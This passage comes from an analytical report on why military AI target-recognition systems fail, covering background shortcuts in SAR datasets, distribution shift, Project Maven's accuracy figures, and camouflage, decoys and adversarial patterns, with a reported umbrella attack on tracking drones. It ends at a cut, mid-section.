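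In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested networks under conditions closer to ordinary use. They trained the networks on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so record the same background repeatedly. The error rate more than doubled on pictures from cameras at new locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced errors at both old and new locations, but the gap between them remained, so the background was not the whole cause.

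Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. Networks could often name the object from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, networks mislabeled up to 87.5% of the images whose foreground they had classified correctly. More accurate networks tended to depend less on the background, but *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that CLIP, a family of large models trained on pictures and captions from the internet, was still clearly worse at naming animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass.

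### MSTAR and the grass around the vehicle

The evidence closest to military use comes from radar. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a public set of SAR images that the US Air Force's research laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and must name the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. The best networks get about 99% right.

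*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies on recognising targets in SAR images still use the MSTAR dataset. It also notes that the vehicle in MSTAR images is always in the centre, the setting is always grass, and most of the public images come from a single location. If a vehicle stood on the same patch of grass in both its training and its test images, a network could learn to identify the patch instead of the vehicle.

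Grass can differ enough for this to work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of plants all affect the echo in radar images. They found that the brightness of the vehicle relative to the ground varied between vehicle types, and that the pattern was much the same in the training and test images. The details of the image collection that might explain this are not public.

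In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on complete MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow (the dark area behind it that the beam cannot reach) and the clutter (the surrounding ground).

| Visible parts of the image | Vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|
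| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and ground | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Ground only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the ground reduced the network's average accuracy nearly as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely between vehicle types. The network correctly identified the ZSU, an anti-aircraft vehicle, in 99% of cases from the vehicle alone. It correctly identified the BTR-70, a personnel carrier, in 6% of cases from the vehicle alone and 70% from the ground alone.

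The table is hard to interpret for two reasons. A black patch is unlike anything in the training images, so some of the loss of accuracy may come from the patch itself. The network also labelled 97% of the ZIL trucks correctly from the ground alone, which accounts for a large part of the 23% average, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may simply default to "ZIL" when uncertain.

Li and colleagues used a different measure, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a team's winnings among its members. Here the team members are the vehicle, the shadow and the ground, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct class. The method removes and restores the parts in every combination and averages how much each part adds. For the ground, the calculation is:

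⅓ × (gain when it is added to nothing) + ⅙ × (gain when added to the vehicle) + ⅙ × (gain when added to the shadow) + ⅓ × (gain when added to both)

Li and colleagues applied this to eight networks with test accuracies between 93% and 98%. The ground's share of the score ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four of the eight it was larger than the vehicle's share. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, got 50% of its score from the ground and only 27% from the vehicle, so a buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that depended most on the grass. They also tracked another network during training and found that the ground's share rose early on, as you would expect if the grass is easier to learn than the vehicle.

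To test a possible cause, they also rescaled the brightness of the ground so that all vehicle types had a similar contrast with their surroundings, and the ground's share fell. It stayed substantial in networks with many adjustable numbers, apparently because these networks could also recognise the ground's texture, which rescaling doesn't change. The exact percentages depend on what the researchers put in place of a missing part, so they are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute amounts.

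The cleanest test comes from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint. Shaya trained separate networks on masked images and tested each on images with the same mask, so the black area was already familiar from training. Masking the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image left only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

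Belloni and colleagues suggest that the grass could contain traces of the vehicle, because radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground and appear in the image beside it. But when Shaya removed a smaller square, of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.9%. These echoes are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, since the useful information was spread through the grass rather than concentrated next to the vehicle.

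Specialists already knew about this problem. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well on MSTAR by using the clutter that training and test images share. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of methods that use the dataset, calls the shared background a major deficiency, and *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) still describes learning from it as a common pitfall. The 2026 paper also shows that a network can learn to rely on a subtle cue. A model trained on images altered with a pixel change that blends into the grass scored 99.3% on test images with the same change and 92.7% on clean ones.

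### New scenes and pretrained models

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used radar on drones to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The vehicles are not centred in the images, and trees or buildings partly hide some of them.

Shaya repeated the masking tests on this dataset in two ways. In the first, the training and test images came from the same scenes. In the second, Shaya trained the network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on the other three.

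| Image content | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

More varied scenery did not remove the shortcut. The same-scene test splits images at random between the training and test sets, and Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. Many test images therefore probably have a near-duplicate in the training set, showing the same vehicle on the same piece of ground.

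In new scenes the network did better without the ground, but only by eight points. The network that received whole images scored 96.8% on held-back images from its training scenes and lost 74 points in the new ones. The remaining 66 points have some other cause, or come from ground that the mask left in, since the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45. On these figures, background dependence accounts for a fairly small part of the failure. Vehicles also look different under trees and between buildings, and accuracy drops when the viewing angle changes.

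Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large and general collection, and adapt it to their task. Pretraining on radar images does not necessarily teach such a model to separate a vehicle from its surroundings. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which learned from about 180,000 SAR images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. It scored almost the same on whole images as ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on photographs, but higher on the ground alone (79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR, and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR). In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on whole images and 26.1% with the ground removed.

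A possible reason is that a model has to learn the texture of terrain to fill in missing pieces of it, and that same texture identifies the vehicle in a familiar place. Shaya did not test this explanation. The comparison covers one radar foundation model with one training method, so it doesn't show whether such models are generally worse in this respect. It does show that pretraining on radar images doesn't solve the problem by itself, and that the usual accuracy figure would not have revealed the difference.

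### When context is useful evidence

A good analyst who sees a blurred shape in a row of dug-in positions uses those positions to help identify it, and software can reasonably use context in the same way. When a distant vehicle covers only a few pixels, its surroundings can contain more information than its shape. Ships are on water in every ocean, so a classifier that expects water around a ship will rarely be wrong.

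How much context helps depends on whether the link between setting and object also holds where the system is used. Suppose that a vehicle's shape favours "truck" by 4 to 1, while the sand around it favours "tank" by 20 to 1, because tanks were 20 times as likely as trucks to be on sand in the training set. If the two clues are independent, they combine to 5 to 1 for "tank", which is correct where the training images were taken. In a region where trucks cross sand as often as tanks do, the sand is not evidence for either, and the right answer is 4 to 1 for "truck". The network cannot detect this difference between the regions, so it still favours "tank" by 5 to 1.

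MSTAR's grass is the worst kind of context because it reflects only where somebody parked each vehicle during the collection. In Shaya's results, adding the ground to the vehicle raised accuracy in familiar scenes by 0.6 points on MSTAR and 3.5 points on ATRNet-STAR. In new scenes, it lowered accuracy by 8 points.

In war, even sensible associations between vehicles and their surroundings tend to fail. Crews move tanks off open ground and into villages, and farmers drive tractors through areas where an army has dug in. An enemy who knows which settings the software associates with military vehicles can deliberately choose a setting that misleads it, with or without patterns designed to do the same. The errors are also uneven, because a classifier that relies on context will miss military vehicles in civilian surroundings and mistake civilian vehicles for military ones in military surroundings.

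An analyst who sees the label "tank" on an object near a known military position may treat the label and the location as two separate reasons to believe the object is a tank. If the network chose the label partly because of the location, the analyst has counted the same evidence twice. It would be safer for the classifier to judge the vehicle alone and for location to be considered in a separate, visible step.

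Researchers have tried several ways to make classifiers rely on the vehicle rather than the background, including cutting out the vehicle before training and pasting it onto other backgrounds. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) presents a network that learns to separate vehicle from clutter without hand-drawn outlines. Shaya makes a more modest suggestion, that anyone who publishes an accuracy figure should also publish the accuracy with only the ground visible and with only the vehicle visible, which takes two extra training runs.

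## When field conditions differ from the training data

Shaya's network misidentified most vehicles in scenes that were not in its training data, and its dependence on the ground explained only a small part of the failure. The general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it processes in use. Armies are especially exposed to it because they rarely know where they will fight next and have difficulty getting training images of enemy vehicles.

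### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. P(x, y) is then the probability of meeting that image with that label, and it splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common an image x is, and P(y) is how common a class y is. P(y | x) is the probability that label y is right for image x, and P(x | y) describes what members of class y look like. Any of these can differ between training and the field.

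With changed inputs (covariate shift), the images are different but the right answer for each image is not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_field(x), while P(y | x) stays the same

Snow, a new sensor or a new viewing angle can make field images differ from the training data. An expert would still recognize a snow-covered tank, but a network can get it wrong because it was trained only on images without snow. Suppose the network's score depends on how sharply the tank's edges stand out. A tank on sand typically scores 6, and the system reports a target at 4 or above. If snow on the hull weakens the edges and halves the score to 3, the system misses the tank.

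With changed class proportions (label shift), each class looks the same as before but is more or less common:

P_train(y) ≠ P_field(y), while P(x | y) stays the same

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 objects were targets and 64% of the system's reports were right. In a quiet sector where only 10 of 1,000 objects are targets, the system would, at the same error rates, report 8 of them along with about 50 harmless objects. Only 14% of its reports would then be right, even though it distinguishes targets from non-targets just as well.

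This is the easiest shift to correct, provided that somebody knows the new proportions:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds in the field ÷ odds in training)

A classifier trained on equal numbers of tanks and trucks might give odds of 4 to 1 that a vehicle is a tank. On a supply road with 20 trucks for every tank, the corrected odds are 4 × 1/20, or 1 to 5, so the probability of a tank falls from 80% to 17%. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the mix of traffic, which can change overnight.

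The third kind is a changed meaning of the label (concept shift):

P_train(y | x) ≠ P_field(y | x)

If the training set labels every pickup truck "civilian" and a militia then starts to move its fighters in pickups of the same model, the same picture now has a different correct label. Neither a sharper camera nor more pictures with the old labels would help. The opposite happens when a tank is destroyed, since the wreck is still a tank but usually no longer a target. Wrecks can also look different from intact tanks. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that the project's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

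Real deployments often combine all three kinds of change. A winter offensive, for example, can bring snow, more tanks and requisitioned lorries at the same time. Software can detect some of these changes from the images alone, such as a large increase in brightness. It can't detect that pickups now carry fighters, because the pickups look the same as before.

### The Air Force missile test

The most widely quoted military example is an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, publicly described a test of the program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account in December 2021, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed the story in a news round-up that month.

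The program at first performed well on slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this data. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

Field conditions differ from the training data mainly in the images the system receives. A missile on its launcher shows a nose, a long body and a row of wheels from the side, but from above the wheels are hidden and the missile looks like a narrow bar on top of a rectangle. A different sensor can also change the sharpness, noise and brightness of the image.

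The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which change worsened performance. The number alone could have a large effect. If the program reported only its best candidate in each image, and each image held four missiles, it could find at most 25% of them, however well it recognised missiles from above. Simpson's account does not indicate that the program worked this way, but does not rule it out.

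The evidence is a general's spoken description, without published data. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. He also did not define "right", which may have meant detection rate, precision or accuracy. Details have also changed in the retelling. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, for example, calls the surface-to-surface missile a surface-to-air one.

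Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said, and he called the program "confidently wrong". The 90% could be the program's average confidence in its answers, or the share of answers in which it was highly confident. Defense One's headline presents it as the program's estimate of its own success rate. On any of these readings, the program's confidence stayed far above its accuracy.

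Defense One links the result to "brittle AI", a term that Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, used in a 2020 report for algorithms that fail outside a narrow set of assumptions. An algorithm can become brittle when too many of its training images come from one viewpoint and too few from others. A car company can send out more vehicles to film pedestrians from every side, but an air force may have a large archive of mostly overhead pictures and no easy way to photograph a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from other angles.

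### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

Project Maven has a longer public record, but the figures describe several tasks and probably several ways of counting.

| Period | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Identify people, cars and types of building in drone video | About 60% right after a few days, about 80% after just over a week |
| Early use in Somalia | Detect people and vehicles in drone video | More than half of detections wrong |
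| Afghanistan and the Philippines, dates not given | Not defined, but apparently includes detecting people | 70% success in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines |
| Published by April 2024 | Identify a tank in several kinds of imagery | Soldiers 84%, Maven about 60%, Maven in snow 30% |

The first row comes from Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which describes a trial with a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed place in the Middle East. The team had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the same region, but the new location still differed enough to matter. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, gave more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals as examples. The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. The article does not explain who checked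 the labels, or whether a box around an empty patch of ground counted as an error.

According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Manson recounts how special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. They later found some use for it, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human viewers had missed. Even so, its detections were wrong more than half the time. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software assessed each video frame separately, so its detections flickered on and off. It also picked up everything, which distracted the analysts.

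It is not clear whether this was the trial that Government Executive reported. If it was, both accounts can still be true. For example, with 100 real objects in view, software that labels 80 correctly, misses 20 and puts 100 more boxes around rocks and shadows has identified 80% of the objects. But 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, are wrong.

*Point, click, destroy* compares Afghanistan with the Philippines and attributes the fall in success to the background, since people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The comparison comes from a reviewer's summary of a book and doesn't define success, so the exact figures deserve little weight. A fall is plausible, though, because networks can rely heavily on backgrounds.

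The figures in the last row, which are the ones people usually quote, come from a Bloomberg report that York (2024) relayed in *NYT* in April. In York's version, the task is to identify a tank, and the 30% figure is for snow. Military Times, writing in March 2026, applies the figures to "objects", gives the low figure as below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, and describes the numbers as Pentagon data. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the Bloomberg report, also refers to objects and says the human comparison group was analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that the training data emphasised deserts.

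York's narrower version is safer to use, though it is still second-hand. None of the three summaries gives the number of images, the distance to the tanks or the number of other objects that Maven misidentified as tanks. They also give no figure for soldiers in snow. People find snow-covered tanks harder to see too, so Maven's 30% is not comparable with the soldiers' 84%.

No newer public figure for Maven's recognition accuracy seems to exist, and Military Times was still using the 2024 numbers two years later. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System's performance has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises held in 2023 and 2024, but that assessment measured staffing. About 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. A platform can achieve this by combining data and passing requests along faster, without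 getting better at telling a tank from a lorry.

Official statements about recognition itself are vague. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from NGA, the US agency that took over Maven's computer-vision work, lists accuracy that would "meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives Maven has helped with. C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI* quotes the agency's director on "important strides" in detecting targets, among other things. However, *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still made ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, it would make 4,000 wrong detections in an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. Computer vision has improved a lot since 2024, so the 60% figure may well be too low for the present system, but only a new test could show by how much.

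### Radar images from a new angle and from a simulator

In laboratory tests, researchers can change one condition at a time, which makes the results easier to interpret. Conditions hardly change in the standard MSTAR test, since the radar's angle differs by only two degrees between the training and test data.

A steeper angle changes a radar image in several ways, and the shadow is the simplest to calculate:

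shadow length = vehicle height ÷ tan(angle below the horizontal)

A tank 2.2 metres high casts a radar shadow on level ground that is 8.2 metres long at a depression angle of 15 degrees, 7.2 metres at 17 degrees, 3.8 metres at 30 degrees and 2.2 metres at 45 degrees. At steeper angles, the radar also reaches more of the roof and less of the sides, so different parts of the vehicle return the strong echoes.

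Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, reported about 99% accuracy on the standard MSTAR test. When they trained at 17 degrees and tested at 30, accuracy was about 96%. This small drop may understate the effect of the change in angle, because the 30-degree test used four vehicle types instead of ten, which left fewer wrong labels to choose from. MSTAR also contains images of a few vehicles at 45 degrees, where published accuracies are usually much lower, so a good result at 30 degrees doesn't show that a system will work at steeper angles.

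An air force that has no radar images of a vehicle can simulate them. Software calculates how radar waves bounce off a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and produces an image for any angle. Real vehicles differ from the model because they have mud, dents, open hatches and equipment tied to the outside. The simulated ground and noise can also differ from real ground and noise, and a network trained on these images may learn features that exist only in the simulator.

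*A SAR dataset for ATR development* (Lewis, Scarnati and colleagues, 2019) describes SAMPLE, a dataset built to measure the gap between simulated and real radar images. It pairs real MSTAR images with simulated ones that match the vehicle's configuration and the radar's settings. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained networks only on the simulated images and tested them only on the real ones. The differences between the two made learning difficult, but the team eventually reached more than 95% accuracy by altering the training images, changing the networks and the loss function, and combining several networks.

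This result is encouraging, but the case was favourable because the builders of SAMPLE knew exactly which vehicles to reproduce and could compare their models with real images. Someone modelling a new enemy launcher from a few parade photographs has neither advantage and will not know how large the remaining gap is.

### Finding the point of failure

Testing a system in good weather and then in a blizzard shows that it fails somewhere in between. A graded test locates the point of failure by worsening one condition in steps while keeping everything else the same.

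Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) popularized testing vision systems on artificially damaged images with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage to ordinary photographs, including snow, fog, noise and several types of blur, each at five strengths. Michaelis and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of test on object detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. The standard detectors they tested kept about 30 to 60% of their original performance on the damaged images. Many newer networks are more robust, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems, but the method is still useful.

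Suppose an army needs a detection rate of at least 80%, and testers gradually move the camera away from the training angle. (These numbers are invented.)

| Change in angle | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 93% | 88% | 62% | 31% |

The individual results show that the system works up to a change of about 10 degrees and then deteriorates quickly, although the average of 74% suggests that it is unsuitable. The next step would be to test at 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees. Testers should track false positives in the same way, because a shift that hides tanks can also make more rocks look like tanks.

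Each step needs enough targets. The usual margin of error for a detection rate p, measured on n independent targets, is roughly:

margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 88% at 10 degrees has a margin of error of about 9 points with 50 targets, so the true rate could be below the required 80%. Using 400 targets would reduce the margin to about 3 points. Proper graded tests are expensive because fifty pictures of the same tank do not count as 50 independent targets.

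Testers also have to try changes in combination, since a system may cope with light fog and with a slightly different angle but fail when both are present. The Air Force test had three changes, so testing every combination of old and new sensor, old and new angle, and one or several missiles would have taken eight tests. The results would have shown whether the angle alone caused the failure or whether the program failed only when the changes were combined.

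Artificial damage is easy to add to images but doesn't reproduce everything that happens outdoors. A program that draws snowflakes over a picture does not bury a tank's tracks, cool its hull or cover the road beside it. Manson told Hendrix that at sea, spray on the lens of a small drone boat could stop an algorithm from tracking a ship. A graded test that only blurred the whole image might miss this problem, because drops cover some parts and leave others sharp.

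### How much accuracy the remedies recover

Remedies are easier to compare by the share of the lost accuracy that they recover:

share recovered = (accuracy after the remedy − accuracy in the field) ÷ (accuracy in training conditions − accuracy in the field)

If a system scores 95% in training conditions, 55% in the field and 75% after a remedy, the remedy has recovered half of the loss. Calculating this share requires all three scores, measured by the same method, and public military accounts almost never include all of them.

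Retraining on site has the best reported result. In the 2017 Maven trial, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80%. Nobody published the accuracy on the archived video, but it can't have been above 100%, so accuracy fell by at most 40 points in the field and retraining recovered at least half of that loss. This assumes that both figures measure the same thing and that 60% is a fair starting point. If the team measured accuracy on footage from the area where it had just collected new examples, the result would also be weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

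The war in Ukraine required a much larger change. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in early 2022 Maven's AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The Americans gathered more satellite images, asked their contractors for better algorithms and retrained them overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The system then began to find targets, but Manson doesn't give its accuracy before or after the retraining. A column on a road is a narrow set of examples, so a network could learn the road and the regular spacing along with the tanks.

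The summaries give no date for the test behind the 30% figure for snow. If the test was run shortly before the figure was published, the problem of recognizing targets in snow was still unsolved after two winters of war, but the test could be older.

Retraining also needs labelled images, and *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 of them. Few people have time to label thousands of vehicles in the first days of a war. A network retrained only on the new images may get worse at the old conditions, so developers normally mix old and new. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how developers and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps improved the Maven Smart System in 90-day cycles. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, and the developers reworked it for different weather. The paper gives no figures for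 the loss or the recovery. This arrangement depends on somebody noticing the decline, which is easier in an exercise, where the organisers know where the targets are.

Some methods can adapt a network to new conditions without labeled images. Many networks rescale each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, using values from the training images. For example, if a feature has an average of 50 and a spread of 20 in training, a tank's edge that produces 90 becomes (90 − 50) ÷ 20 = 2. Haze reduces contrast, so the average might fall to 35, the spread to 10 and the tank's edge to 55, which the training values rescale to only 0.25. If the software recalculates the average and spread from the hazy images, the result is (55 − 35) ÷ 10 = 2 again.

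Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. On Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, the method reduced a common network's error score from 76.7 to 62.2, on a scale where an older network scores 100. That removes about a fifth of the error for very little work. The method can restore weak contrast, but it can't recover a gun barrel covered by snow. It can also go wrong if the new images contain an unusual mix of objects, because a feature's average then changes for reasons unrelated to the weather.

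Collecting more varied images before deployment avoids having to rush later. Shaya's networks did far better when the training set covered every type of scene, though near-duplicate images probably account for part of the difference. The Pentagon gathered a huge collection of images of Chinese ships for a possible war in the Pacific. Manson told Bateman that the resulting algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but developers had trouble getting them to run on different makers' drones. Images from a satellite or port camera also may not prepare a network for the view from a small boat.

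Simulation is most useful for objects that nobody can photograph. The SAMPLE experiments suggest that it can recover most of the lost performance when the simulated vehicles closely match the real ones. There is much less reason to expect this when the match is poor. Even a few real images are valuable for checking the simulator.

None of this helps when the correct label for an object has changed. If pickups have become military transport, somebody has to decide which ones count as targets and on what evidence, and the image may not show which ones do.

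A simpler precaution is to use the system only in conditions where it has passed a graded test. A drone records its camera angle, and the software can estimate blur and brightness, so the system could withhold its labels outside the tested range. This would not restore the lost accuracy, and analysts would have to search those images themselves. In the Air Force test, however, the rule would have replaced the program's answers on overhead images, about three-quarters of which were wrong, with a notice that the program had not been tested from that angle.

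## Camouflage, decoys and deceptive patterns

Bad weather makes targets harder to recognise, but an opponent can look for the cases a system gets wrong and make them common. Suppose a system finds 95% of tanks in the open and 40% of tanks under netting. If one test tank in twenty is under a net, the overall detection rate is about 92%. If the enemy then notices which tanks survive and puts nets over nine in ten, the rate falls to about 46%, even though the software and the tanks haven't changed.

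Camouflage is a distribution shift that the opponent controls and can repeat. Unlike snow, an army can respond when developers retrain the system, for example by repainting its trucks. Average performance on a test set is therefore a poor guide to performance against an opponent. The detection rate against the best disguise the opponent can afford would be more useful.

Hiding a target causes misses, and a decoy causes false positives. A pattern that somebody has computed against a particular network can cause either.

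### Nets, paint and tyres

Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. In March 2026 he told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". His claim is more credible because it admits a weakness in the kind of product his company makes. But it is one maker's spoken estimate, given without a count of targets. He also did not define "capture", which could mean finding a vehicle or keeping a lock on it. The article cites Maven's 60% and 30% figures in support, but neither shows that camouflage is the cause.

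CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* takes nearly the opposite view, that AI software counters camouflage and decoys that can deceive the human eye. It reports that the range of target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat. That figure measures how far away the software can lock on, not how many camouflaged vehicles it finds. CSIS adds that the models need continuous updates as opponents refine their methods, so both accounts could be right at different times.

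A drone maker said in the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised the share of drones hitting their targets in one brigade from 20% to 80%, partly because the software can follow a target through shadows and treelines. His claim is also compatible with Matviyuk's estimate, but these are a seller's preliminary results, and they measure hits rather than the share of hidden vehicles that software finds by itself.

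How much a net conceals depends on the viewing distance. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses web photographs of seven types of military vehicle, including the M1A2 and T-90 tanks. The vehicles are under foliage in 93 of the images and under netting in 141. Most of the photographs are ground-level close-ups that still show the vehicle clearly, so the difficulty is telling similar models apart. The same net might hide the vehicle altogether from a drone a kilometre away, but that cannot be tested with these photographs.

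Paint can make a vehicle easier for people to see but harder for software to classify. Pictures of Russian army trucks with zebra stripes appeared in late May 2026. The War Zone's *Russian trucks get dazzle paint to throw off AI enabled drones* describes white paint over the original dark green, covering most surfaces down to the tyres. The stripes are supposedly meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. According to RFE/RL, the drone's operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* attributes the stated purpose of the stripes to a Russian blogger.

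Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes trucks look different from the images the classifier was trained on. He expects any one design to work only briefly. The developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and the Russians could then change the paint. A truck with a swirling pattern had already appeared by then.

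None of these reports gives a measured effect. Defence Express, a Ukrainian military publication quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, doubts that stripes matter once a human operator has a truck in view, and says an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice them. Vesti.bg also cites Tochnyi, a group that works from public sources, which counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May. To judge whether the stripes work, one would need to know how many striped and plain trucks were on the roads and how many of each the drones hit.

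Russia tried something similar in 2023, when it put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres give "a lot of computer vision models" difficulty in identifying a plane. She was well placed to know, but she was speaking of models in general. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reports that American officials confirmed the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles, which goes beyond Moore's quoted words.

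### Decoys

RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, but does not mention any missile hitting one. A painted outline looks like an aircraft only to a camera overhead. It has no height to cast a radar shadow and no warm engine. A decoy meant to fool several kinds of sensor has to reproduce more of the real object, so it costs more.

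Decoys reduce precision even when the system still finds the same share of real targets. Suppose an army with 20 missile launchers adds 60 decoys, and the system still finds 16 of the launchers but also mistakes 30 decoys for launchers. Only 35% of its reports are then right. A test that counted only missed launchers would show no effect from the decoys.

Large numbers of decoys can also cause misses. If the decoys stand out more than launchers under nets, they can fill the short list of candidates that the first stage passes to the classifier, so the classifier never receives the launchers.

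### The FlyTrap umbrella

An attacker with a copy of a network can increase its errors by adjusting the colours of a pattern, without changing the network's weights. Researchers call such a pattern adversarial. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the network and black-box if not.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (*FlyTrap*, 2025) printed deceptive patterns on umbrellas and tested them on drones that follow a person. These drones draw a box around the person and fly closer when the box shrinks, as it does when the person walks away. The umbrella makes the tracking software draw its box around a small part of the pattern, so the drone approaches even though the person hasn't moved. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a box half as wide as it should be would bring a drone from 12 metres to 6.

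The team flew three consumer drones ten times each, without access to their software:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in six, within 6 m in three, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Six crashes |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Eight crashes |

A person can catch a drone with a net gun at 9 metres, as the team did in a demonstration. With only ten flights, the 60% rate has a margin of error of about 31 points. Both drones that crashed also started within a few steps of the umbrella.

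Only one of the umbrellas fooled all three drones, and its pattern looks rather like a standing person. Part of the effect may therefore come from the drones simply mistaking a picture of a person for a real one. In tests on recorded video, a plain photograph of the tracked person scored 36% on the team's measure of success, compared with 54% for the best type of computed pattern.

The study also reports success rates of 100%, but these come from a drone that the team built itself, using networks it knew. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size. Trials started 6 to 12 metres away, so some began inside the 9-metre limit for capture. The results for a crash, which required a distance of half a metre, are more informative. Two patterns designed to keep working as the drone approached succeeded every time, and the four without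 that feature never did.

### Missing boxes and wrong boxes

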